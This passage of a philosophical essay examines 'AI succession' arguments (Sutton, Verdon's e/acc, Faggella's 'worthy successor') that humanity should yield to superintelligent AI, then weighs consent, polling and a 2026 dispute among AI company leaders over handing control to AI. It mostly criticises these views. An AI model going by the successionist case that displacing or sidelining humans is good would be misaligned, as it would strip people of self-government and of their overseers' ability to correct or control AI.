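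Sutton asserts the first claim. He accepts the second only with a qualification, because he encourages people to feel positive about succession but admits that some possible outcomes are bad. He comes closest to the third when he warns people against feeling entitled to control the future.

Inevitability can't establish the third claim. A murderer can't excuse himself on the grounds that his victim would have died eventually, because the victim was entitled to the years in between. Likewise, even if succession is bound to happen within three centuries, people alive today can still object to someone who brings it about in ten years.

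The word "inevitable" is also ambiguous. It can describe something that will happen whatever anyone does, like the death of the sun, or something that will happen only because enough people will choose to act in a certain way, like a bank holiday traffic jam. Sutton's second and third premises concern what researchers will do, so succession would be inevitable in the second sense. A researcher who says nobody can stop it is partly predicting his own behaviour. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton has recently set up Oak Lab with a former student.

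He might reply that others would do the work if he stopped. That may be true, but a man who steals a television from a shop during a riot can say the same, and the shopkeeper still has a complaint against him.

Someone who accepted Sutton's forecast that AI succession is inevitable would have a reason to change their demands, but not to drop them. Nobody has a duty to prevent something that nobody can prevent, and people might achieve more by working to make the successors safer or to secure humans a share of the wealth than by pursuing a hopeless ban.

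### Sutton's case for pride

Sutton has separate reasons for thinking that people should welcome succession. In his interview with Patel, they amount to the following argument.

1. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building intelligence is a great success in that effort.
2. From the point of view of the universe, it also begins a fourth great stage. First there was dust, then stars, then life, and now there will be designed beings.
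3. Designed beings are an advance on living things, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Designers understand what they make, so they can change it in new ways and at new speeds.
4. People can choose whether to regard these beings as their offspring.
5. Therefore, people should be proud of giving rise to them.

His talk in Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) takes part of its title from this idea. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he urged the same conference to look at AI with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

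The first premise gives scientists a good reason to be proud, but they can be proud of understanding something without wanting it to take over, as virologists can be of understanding smallpox. The second premise is the stage argument with the history of the stars added at the beginning, and Williams had already denied that the universe has a point of view.

The third premise fits current AI badly, because builders who let a machine find things out for itself may understand the result little better than parents understand their baby's brain. Sutton has done more than most people to explain why this approach succeeds. His essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that methods relying on more and more computing power beat methods that build in researchers' own knowledge. He told Patel that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and other games, improved on its predecessor because it learned only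 from experience, without human knowledge.

The fourth premise weakens the conclusion. If Sutton may choose to see machines as his offspring, his neighbour may choose not to without being mistaken. Patel added that kinship would not be enough in any case, because the Nazis were human and people would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them.

Sutton replied that people's attitudes to change depend on how good they think things are now, and he thinks they are "pretty bad". Patel compared this with Russia before the revolution, arguing that someone there could have been right that the country needed change and still have been wise to ask what the Bolsheviks planned.

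Sutton also warned against thinking that humans should always have things their way because they were here first. He called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants. That is a reasonable reply to someone who wants humans to rule the galaxy forever, but people can object to being displaced without claiming permanent rule. The charge of aggression also applies to people who build a superintelligence, since they impose a future on everyone else far more than those who ask them not to build it.

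Sutton also argues that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. They may still want to keep the influence they have. A government that abolished elections could not justify doing so by telling each voter that her ballot had been only one among forty million.

Instead of control, he wants "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. That would protect humans as long as successors gained something from dealing with them. He also told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed, and called this a very important point. If he is right, people have a complaint when others impose succession on them. This principle is hard to reconcile with his forecast, because people who will lose their place whether or not they agree are not giving it up voluntarily.

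### Verdon's appeal to thermodynamics

The physicist Guillaume Verdon based his version of the inevitability argument on physics. Under the name Beff Jezos, he co-founded effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement to develop technology as fast as possible. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), he and a co-writer say that e/acc follows the "will of the universe", their term for a thermodynamic tendency towards civilisations that capture and use more and more energy. They add that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of life and intelligence.

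Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) concludes that, if people take the idea of human-level AI seriously, the movement's aim is to speed up humanity's extinction and replacement by machines. That goes further than Verdon's text. Having no particular allegiance to humans doesn't necessarily mean planning to replace them, although it gives people reason to be nervous.

Verdon draws on the work of another physicist, Jeremy England. When a system releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T* through a sequence of microscopic steps, that sequence is *e*^(*Q*/*kT*) times as likely as its reverse, given where each starts, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. So changes that release a lot of heat are very hard to undo. England suggested that matter driven by an outside energy source, as sunlight drives life on earth, will therefore tend to settle into arrangements that absorb and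 give off energy well.

None of this implies that such arrangements are good. Burning down a library releases a great deal of heat, so the formula makes it overwhelmingly more likely than the ashes turning back into books, but that is no reason to burn libraries. Banning advanced AI would also be as consistent with thermodynamics as building it, just as resisting successors would be part of evolution.

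### Faggella's worthy successor

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing firm, cares more than Verdon about what kind of successor humanity gets. In 2025 he held a symposium called "Worthy Successor" for about 100 guests in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. The Center for Genetics and Society reproduces the opening of Wired's report on the event. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes from Faggella's writing and a podcast interview. Together, these sources give the following argument.

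1. The important thing is to keep "the torch of life" alive, whether or not humans are the ones who carry it.
2. A being with more capability, intelligence and ability to survive has more moral value.
3. An artificial intelligence could have more of all these than the whole of humanity, and could spread through the galaxies.
4. Human-level AI will probably arrive soon, and humanity will probably fade out not long afterwards, without much control over the process.
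5. Therefore, the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create a successor so powerful and wise that people would gladly prefer it to humanity as the one to decide the future of life.

The second premise is the weakest. Faggella's definition of a worthy successor lists capability, intelligence and ability to survive, and then adds "(subsequently) moral value", as if it followed from the first three. But cockroaches may well outlast humanity, and a chess program can beat the world champion, and neither fact gives them more moral value than a person. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asks instead whether AI heirs would be conscious and whether they would be separate individuals. An unconscious machine could fill the galaxies for a billion years and nobody would be there to enjoy it. Faggella elsewhere requires consciousness, which makes his view more attractive but means that capability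 and survival are not enough.

His conclusion requires people to be glad to hand over the decision, which is a high standard. Many would not be glad, whatever the successor was like. Faggella could say that they would be if they were wiser, but he would then be asking them to defer to a judgement they don't share, as Agar did with post-persons. Even a person who gladly lets someone else decide may not be willing to disappear, just as a patient who wants her surgeon to make every decision during an operation still expects to wake up.

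On Faggella's podcast, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed that humanity's successor should be a civilisation made wiser with the help of AI. Such a civilisation could include humans, so people could accept it as a better judge of the future without agreeing that humanity should fade out.

The fourth premise allows a more modest reading of Faggella's argument. If humanity is going to fade out anyway, it would be better to leave the universe to something good, and he told Sutner's podcast that people could at least try to find "a nice way of bowing out". This is sensible advice, and compatible with every objection to succession. A woman who makes a will wants her money to go to the right people after her death, but she hasn't agreed to die sooner. She would have a complaint against an heir who hastened her death, however well he planned to spend the money. Faggella seems to accept some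 of this, since he told Wired that, if anything, he was advocating slower progress in AI.

### Should less intelligent people give way?

In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel argues that people need to create a new humanism before "AI successionists" win. She asked Sutton whether less intelligent people should accept being displaced by more intelligent people. Her question is a good test for anyone who thinks superior intelligence entitles successors to take humanity's place.

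Answering yes would be consistent but appalling, because it would allow a gifted minority to take over a country, or a family to leave everything to its cleverest child and throw the others out of the house.

If a successionist denies that more intelligent people may replace less intelligent ones, the obvious reason is that less intelligent people are still persons. But all humans will still be persons when superintelligence arrives, so the same reason protects them from being replaced by machines.

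A successionist could reply that the gap between two humans is tiny compared with the gap between humans and a superintelligence. That is the best answer available, but it changes the principle. Greater intelligence would now entitle a being to displace others only if the difference were enormous, and the successionist would have to explain why an enormous difference matters when a large one does not. The philosophers who debated post-persons looked for a convincing explanation and did not find one.

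Sutton could also fairly reply that he is only predicting that the more intelligent will tend to gain power, whether or not they should. But then his fourth premise gives nobody a reason to yield to them.

### Whether there is a universal goal

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, and Samuel both reject the idea that the universe has a goal for humans to serve. If they are right, successionists cannot appeal to the will of the universe or its four great stages to argue that humans should step aside. At Faggella's symposium, the writer Ginevra Davis proposed "cosmic alignment", building AI to look for universal values that humans have not yet discovered. But if nobody has discovered these values, nobody knows whether they justify succession or instead require AI to look after the humans who created it.

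Successionists have a stronger argument if they appeal to human values instead of a cosmic goal. People already value knowledge, friendship and the relief of suffering. If successors would have more of these, people have a reason by their own standards to create them. Shiller's case for artificial minds can take this form.

But it also brings in everything else that people value. Most of those who care about knowledge and friendship also want their grandchildren to have lives of their own, and many want their religion or language to continue. A successionist can't rely on human values to show that machine lives would be good and then dismiss those values as parochial when they favour humans. Someone would have to weigh all these values together, and the result could well be a world with both humans and successors.

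### A preference for one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, an AI safety researcher, objected to successionism in 2025 because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to strangers with similar qualities. She did not claim that humans have any special value, and she agreed that a definition of moral value that required a biological body would be hard to justify. She would not sterilise or kill her family to make room for people who were cleverer, kinder and happier.

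This avoids Page's charge, at least as he put it, because Panickssery doesn't say that silicon minds are inferior. A successionist's best reply is that her preference gives no reason to anyone who lacks it. Sutton doesn't have to share her love for her family, and he may sincerely feel that intelligent machines are his kind. She also traces her preference to biology, but the thief's preferences came from biology too.

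The reply is correct about preferences, but her example contains more than a preference. Even people who have never met her relatives, and would not like them if they did, are not permitted to sterilise them. Her love explains why she would be heartbroken, but everyone else has to leave her relatives alone because those relatives have claims over their own bodies and lives.

The preference has to suffice without other arguments only if humanity disappears without force, as in *Childless Succession*. In that case, it gives Panickssery a good reason to have children, persuade other people to have them and vote against paying for machine heirs, but it doesn't entitle her to overrule couples who feel differently.

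Panickssery would accept a very gradual improvement of humanity in which each generation approved of the next, as when apes slowly became human. She contrasts this with a story about chimpanzees that farm llamas for meat. The llamas gradually become clever and morally good, then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Sutton's forecast covers both kinds of change, since he predicts succession either to AI or to augmented humans. A successionist might therefore win Panickssery over by proposing that humans augment themselves slowly, but the AI systems companies are now building are much more like the llamas.

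### Why successionist beliefs spread

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, asked in October 2025 why these beliefs catch on. He was less interested in whether they are true. His account can be put in four steps.

1. Thinking about advanced AI is painful. People who build it want to believe that they are doing good, but they may also believe that it could kill or displace everyone they love. Others are sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete.
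2. Ideas that relieve this tension spread more easily than ideas that don't.
3. The idea that replacement would be good, heroic or inevitable relieves it.
4. People can put that idea together from others they already respect, such as moral progress, pride in one's children and the grandeur of cosmic evolution.

The first step is plausible. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* describes powerful companies that spend enormous sums to make AI more capable while acknowledging that it could wipe out humanity. An engineer at such a company has an obvious motive to hope that human extinction would not be so bad.

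Vallor points to a different cause in *What's driving transhumanism to become more popular these days?* (2026), an interview with Samuel for Vox. She says people are lonelier, more tired and less able to have faith in one another. She regards contempt for humanity as a symptom of this, though its supporters present it as a more enlightened way of thinking. Status may also play a part. The writer Jasmine Sun, whose June 2026 interview Qureshi summarises, observes that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, and that start-ups win prestige by announcing that they will replace all human labour.

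But explaining why people believe something doesn't refute it. A doctor may believe in a vaccine because she invented it and stands to make a fortune, and the vaccine may still work. Successionists can also explain their opponents' beliefs in this way. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes Sutton saying that organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI are stoking it. Some people do build careers on warning about AI, as well as on making it. And evolution would probably have made humans want their own kind to continue whether or not that was important.

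Kulveit's account can still affect how much weight to give other people's opinions. Suppose that an engineer who needs to feel good about her work has a 60 per cent chance of coming to welcome succession, whether it would be good or bad. Her welcoming it is then no evidence either way. If the chance were still 60 per cent if succession would be good, but only 30 per cent if it would be bad, her opinion would double the odds that it would be good. So when insiders seem to be converging on successionism, outsiders should ask whether they would have done so even if succession would be bad.

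Insiders' opinions have consequences even when they are poor evidence. Sun points out that very few people have the technical skill to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs may shape decisions that affect all of civilisation. She found it troubling that prominent people in the field could not even agree that humans should stay in control, because this disagreement makes it hard to advance safety policy.

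## 2023 to 2026: whose consent superhuman AI would need

If a few engineers and executives decide what happens to everyone, the rest can object that nobody asked them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that Tegmark co-founded, made this objection in an open letter in March 2023. As Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) recount, it asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and said that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions. The institute called on AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, but the leading companies carried on.

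In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers would build such AI safely and keep it under control, and until the plan also had strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, they include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from both left and right.

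Both conditions have to hold, so the prohibition would stay in place if scientists still thought superintelligence uncontrollable or if the public still didn't want it. But the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how much support counts as strong, or who would measure it.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense and simply required adequate safety measures. His description fits the safety condition but not the requirement for public support. A drug company that proves its pill safe and effective doesn't also have to show that the public wants it on sale. Anyone who asks more of AI companies needs an account of the consent that superintelligence would require, and there are four main candidates.

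- *Unanimity.* Nobody may build successors unless every person agrees.
- *Majority rule.* A majority may decide for everyone.
- *Reasonable agreement.* Builders may go ahead if they follow principles that reasonable people would accept, whether or not anyone has actually accepted them.
- *No grave risk.* Builders need nobody's consent, but they may not put other people in serious danger.

### Unanimity

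Requiring unanimity would apply the consent rule that doctors follow with a single patient to all humanity. A single refusal would defeat it, and if 1 per cent of the world's eight billion people said no, there would be 80 million refusals. Even if each person independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, there would be eight refusals on average, and the chance of none would be about *e*^(−8), or 1 in 3,000. The last few people to agree could also demand almost anything in return.

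A veto on superintelligence would also harm people who had not agreed to it. About 60 million people die each year. If superhuman researchers could prevent one in a hundred of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. If imposing any such harm required unanimous agreement, nobody could build superintelligence or forbid it. Supporters of unanimity therefore have to say what happens when people disagree, and people would also disagree about how to settle that.

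They can reply that building superhuman AI is different from forbidding it. A woman who won't let her neighbour store explosives under their shared floor hasn't wronged him, even if he would have made a fortune. People generally have a stronger claim to be kept out of danger than to receive a benefit. But her refusal counts for so much because of the danger. She would have no veto if he only wanted to store old newspapers that she found ugly.

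Each person does keep a veto over changes to her own body, however the rest of humanity votes.

### What a majority may decide

A majority vote gives every voter an equal say and nobody a veto, but someone has to decide who votes. A village may vote to dam its own river, but that does not entitle it to flood the next village down the valley. Similarly, Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so even if all of them wanted superintelligence, the other 96 per cent of humanity would have had no say.

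The electorate could also come to include digital minds. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) argues that most legal systems could already make AI systems legal persons, though he thinks they should not. He adds that the question may one day be whether AI systems recognise humans under the law. Human voters who want to keep their influence would have to decide who gets a vote before digital minds outnumber them.

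A majority cannot consent to some things on everyone's behalf. The passengers on a ferry may vote on where to stop for lunch, but not on whether to throw a passenger overboard. Nor may they vote to take a shortcut through a minefield if some of them object, even though everyone would probably survive.

Political rights are a less obvious example. Suppose 70 per cent of a country's voters think an AI system would make better laws than their parliament. They are free to ask its advice and vote as it recommends every time. But if they abolish elections and put the system in charge, they also take away the votes of the other 30 per cent, which were not theirs to give away. Mill thought people should not be able to give away even their own freedom completely, by selling themselves into slavery, because the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be free not to be free.

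People who are not yet born cannot vote. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every law naturally expires after 19 years. Letting every law expire that often would make a country chaotic to run, and no generation can avoid shaping the lives of the next. People who build a city on a flood plain leave their grandchildren at risk of flooding, but the grandchildren can build a wall or move. If today's voters permanently handed government to AI, people born in 2080 would live under a decision they could not change. Habermas made a similar complaint on behalf of children whose parents choose their genes.

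### What reasonable people would accept

Scanlon's test is whether people could reasonably reject a principle. Under it, one person could not veto superintelligence out of spite, but the objections of a minority in serious danger would count even if everyone else outvoted it.

People haven't agreed to something just because they would have if asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the example of a man who doesn't know on Monday that his painting is valuable, and would have sold it for $100 if asked. On Tuesday he learns its true worth. Nobody can force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday. The hypothetical agreement can at most help to show that the price was fair. Likewise, an AI company may be right that reasonable people would accept its plans, but it still doesn't have their permission.

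It is also hard to work out what reasonable people would accept. A principle that let companies build superintelligence whenever they expected to profit would expose everyone to whatever risks they chose to run, so anyone could reject it. A dying patient whom superintelligence might save could reject a principle that forbade it for ever, even after scientists had shown how to make it safe. A principle that allowed building it only after proof of safety looks more promising, but the patient may die before scientists can provide that proof.

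Suppose rushing would give her a 50 per cent chance of a cure and everyone else a 10 per cent chance of being killed. Contractualists compare individual complaints without adding them together. If they discount each complaint by its probability, hers is the strongest, and she seems entitled to endanger eight billion people. If they don't discount, each person who would die in a catastrophe has a complaint as strong as hers, and their far greater number breaks the tie. But the same reasoning would seem to forbid driving, since it is certain to kill somebody each year. Contractualists have not agreed on a solution.

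Although the test concerns hypothetical agreement, it does support giving the public some say through actual votes. People have good reason to want a voice in decisions that will transform their lives, so they could reasonably reject a principle that left those decisions to a few companies.

### The duty not to endanger others

AI companies have a duty not to expose the public to grave danger, and they can meet it without public support. The Terrans' complaint against the Cosmists rested on this duty.

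By that standard, some leading scientists' estimates are alarming. Common Dreams reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. British safety regulators have treated a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death as about the most that an industrial hazard may impose on a member of the public. Hinton's lower figure, if spread evenly over ten years, is roughly 1 in 100 a year, or a hundred times that limit.

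The estimate may be badly wrong. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little to support them. But even if Hinton's figure were fifty times too high, the risk would still be twice the limit, and the figure could also be too low. A company that wants to run the risk should have to show that it is low, just as the owner of a chemical plant can't dismiss the neighbours' fears by pointing out that nobody has calculated the exact chance of an explosion.

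This is the simplest ground for objecting, because it can be established without a vote. It also explains why public support would not be enough by itself, since a majority of a town can't permit the plant's owner to endanger the minority.

But it gives no ground for objecting to perfectly safe superintelligence. If AI systems governed a country wisely, with no poverty and no chance of disaster, but the inhabitants could never again change a law, many people would think something was still wrong. So the duty not to endanger others can't be all that builders owe them.

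### Agreeing because refusal would be ruinous

A vote for superintelligence might not be meaningful consent if the voters had no tolerable alternative. Individuals under pressure to enhance themselves, or to become machines as in Moravec's forecast, could be in this position. Whole countries could be too, if each feared being helpless against the first rival to build superintelligence.

Consent can be valid even when the alternative is terrible. A patient who will die without an operation can still consent to it, and her surgeon is not taking advantage of her. But if the surgeon had poisoned her, he couldn't defend himself by pointing to her consent. An AI company is in a similar position if it helps start a race and then points out that the public wants its country to win.

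This affects how to interpret public support. A voter who supports building superintelligence because China is building it may prefer that both countries stop. Pollsters would have to ask her what she would choose if an enforceable agreement bound everyone. Even if she would choose to stop, she might sensibly support her own country's programme until such an agreement exists.

### Choices that nobody can undo

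Ezra Klein, a *New York Times* columnist, asks Americans to imagine a button. If they press it, China becomes the world's only superpower, so far ahead that Americans barely understand what is happening in science or world affairs. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than they have ever had, and may no longer need to work. But they can never get control back. Klein thinks AI's inventors hope for a more extreme version of this bargain, with AI in China's place.

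Permanence matters because one reason to accept defeat in an election is that there will be another one. Suppose that 55 per cent of voters agree to let AI govern, and a tenth of those supporters regret it after five years, leaving support at 49.5 per cent. Voters can undo the decision if it is reversible, but otherwise a majority will live permanently under a system they don't want. If the original vote had required a two-thirds majority to pass, at least 60 per cent would still support the decision after a tenth of its supporters had changed their minds. Many countries require more than a simple majority to amend their constitutions for similar reasons, although even amendments can usually be repealed.

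A higher threshold gives more power to the minority that wants to keep things as they are. With a two-thirds rule, just over a third of voters can keep a cure from everyone else, and refusing is irreversible for patients who die in the meantime. But a country that votes no can still vote yes the next year, which it can't do after handing over control. This is a good reason to require more agreement for the handover, provided that waiting leaves the choice open. The argument would be weaker if a hostile power were about to build its own superintelligence, or if humanity faced some other disaster that only superintelligence could prevent.

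Some choices can be reversed in law but not in practice. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science. Parliament could repeal a law that put AI in charge of the electricity grid, but if no engineer remembered how to run the grid, repeal would do little to restore human control.

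### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans seem to want slower progress. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

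The Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar question asked in February, with "not sure" as an extra option. In that poll, 63 per cent answered "too quickly", almost the same as in the other poll. But only 19 per cent chose "about the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly", while 16 per cent were not sure. The extra option seems to have attracted mostly people who would otherwise have said they were content with the pace, though this is only suggestive because the polls were eight months apart.

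Answers about what to do depend much more on how the question is worded. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 American adults in late September. Of these, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 per cent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI down. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

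In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults earlier the same month, 48 per cent favoured pausing AI development to reduce its risks, 31 per cent wanted it to continue and 22 per cent didn't know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Someone who wanted a temporary pause could give the cautious answer in all three polls without contradicting themselves, but a newspaper could describe that person as wanting to stop AI, pause it or only slow it down.

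Unlike those questions, the ones reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) were specifically about superintelligence. Two thousand American adults took part in the weeks before the institute released its statement. They first read a description of "superhuman AI", which mentioned that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks. Then 64 per cent said either that nobody should ever develop it (30 per cent) or that developers should first confirm that they could control it and make it safe. Another 16 per cent wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

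Many respondents saw good reasons both to build superhuman AI and not to build it. Ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build it according to 58 per cent, while 66 per cent said the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to, and 65 per cent said the same about AI replacing human decision-making. Respondents judged each reason separately, so they may not have thought extinction and the loss of human decision-making equally serious, but the result suggests that their worry about losing control isn't only about dying.

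Advocates have sometimes exaggerated the findings. Tegmark said that 95 per cent of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. The institute's press release says that 5 per cent supported unregulated development, so he seems to have counted everyone else as an opponent, including people with no firm opinion. His colleague Anthony Aguirre said that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, but "We did", although they had asked only 2,000 Americans. All these polls covered only the United States, so they don't show what the other 96 per cent of the world's people want.

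### Why an opinion is not consent

Even a perfect poll of the whole world would not show that people had consented to superhuman AI. A person gives consent to somebody, for something in particular. A homeowner who tells a market researcher that she enjoys having visitors has not invited him to visit. A surgical patient also learns what the surgeon plans to do before consenting, whereas poll respondents have to imagine what superintelligence would be like. And the people in a sample can't give permission on anyone else's behalf, even if their answers help to predict what others think.

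Using AI isn't consent to superintelligence either, any more than buying one of Moravec's cleaning robots would be consent to a takeover. A hostile opinion isn't automatically a legitimate objection. But the poll results are evidence of how people might vote if they were allowed to, and they make it hard for a company to claim that the public has silently accepted its plans. The institute's survey also gives some idea of who people think should decide. Their top choices were international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the companies in fourth place.

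### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of the AI companies joined the argument about consent in the days after Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for the news site Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, so long as this happened safely. Mills cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions.

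Mills connected this view with remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. In a February interview, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

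Amodei answered the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and made the following argument.

1. For thousands of years, supporters of autocracy have claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy.
2. Even if they were right, which he doubts, nobody should "sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".
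3. The same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report. Both accounts can be true, since some of a company's employees may hold a view its chief executive rejects.

Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against a handover. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept "a 'handover' of society to AI". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or stop, or that governments should intervene. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". He also said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

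Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. The accusation is partly fair, but it also applies to Anthropic. The Straits Times notes that, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, and each version directly speeds up work on the next. All three men have reason to tell a worried public that humans will stay in charge, so their assurances are weak evidence that humans will.

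### Governing and doing a task

Amodei's main defence was that his critics had confused letting AI govern with letting it complete particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He opposes letting AI govern. He thinks that automating particular tasks will often save lives, but that it may be right to limit this where it destroys jobs too quickly or lets AI build its own successors without meaningful supervision.

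The distinction is sound. When an AI system designs a drug, someone else has chosen the disease, can test the result and can give the job to another system. Governing means deciding what goals to pursue when people disagree, and making that decision binding on those who opposed it. Letting an AI system carry out a chosen task does not mean letting it choose the goals.

One of Amodei's own suggestions crosses this line. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mills quotes, describes a future economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think "makes sense to reward in humans", perhaps guided by human values. Deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do. Amodei offered the idea only as a possibility, and it would be compatible with his present view if voters could overrule the systems.

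Giving AI enough separate tasks can also amount to letting it govern. If an official has to approve 400 AI-written benefit decisions in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each one, assuming she takes no breaks. With so little time, she is hardly deciding who gets the money, even if she signs every letter.

In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gives his own views and describes the same process in business. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. Human managers only slow it down, so its owners have a strong incentive to let the AI systems run it. If this happens throughout the economy, humans lose their leading place in commerce without anyone having proposed it.

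This is the hardest case for any account of consent because each owner agrees to what happens in his own company and each customer agrees to buy its products, but nobody asks anyone about the combined result. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) describes a lecture in which Ball said that people in the industry accept this future because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. To give the public a real choice, legislators would have to act before the separate decisions added up, for example by requiring human directors or limiting what companies may hand over to AI.

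### Self-government as a ground of objection

According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, Ball also argued that humans should stay in charge of civilisation because they built it. That history is a weak basis for continued control, because the descendants of a city's founders aren't entitled to rule everyone who moves there later.

Amodei's comparison with autocracy suggests a better basis, the principle that people who have to obey laws should have a say in making them. This principle doesn't depend on humans governing well. A man who manages his savings badly is still entitled to manage them, and the inhabitants of a colony can demand independence even if the imperial governor is more competent than anyone they would elect. The people in *Surpassed* can therefore legitimately object if they lose their say in the laws that bind them, even if they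 are safe, rich and kindly treated. Scanlon's point about security gives them a second reason, since without political power they could not protect the rest of what they had.

The objection gives humans a claim to a say in their own government, but it doesn't entitle them to remain the best scientists or the richest investors, or to rule successors. If successors are persons living under the same laws, they have the same claim to a say. Humans could then demand a secure share of power, or separate institutions for their own affairs, but not sole control.

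Amodei's "never" is probably also too strong. Democracies already let unelected judges decide trials and independent central banks set interest rates, partly because experts do these jobs better than voters would. This is acceptable because voters can elect a parliament that changes the banks' instructions or replaces their governors. An AI system could have similar authority without ending self-government, as long as people could take it back in practice.

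In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that they could. He accepts that Amodei has consistently opposed government by AI, but thinks that neither Amodei nor his rivals have a plan for preventing it, and that phrases like "democratic control" hide this. Every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, anyone with a sound objection to losing self-government also has a sound objection to building superintelligence, however gentle it would be.

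A ban could threaten self-government too. The Harvard Salient objects that Ball's own remedies would confine knowledge of advanced AI to a few trusted companies and the state, giving them great power over everyone else. That danger depends partly on who imposes the restrictions. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would prohibit the development of superintelligence and create a federal agency to oversee AI. If Congress passed it, Americans who disagreed could campaign for candidates who would repeal it.
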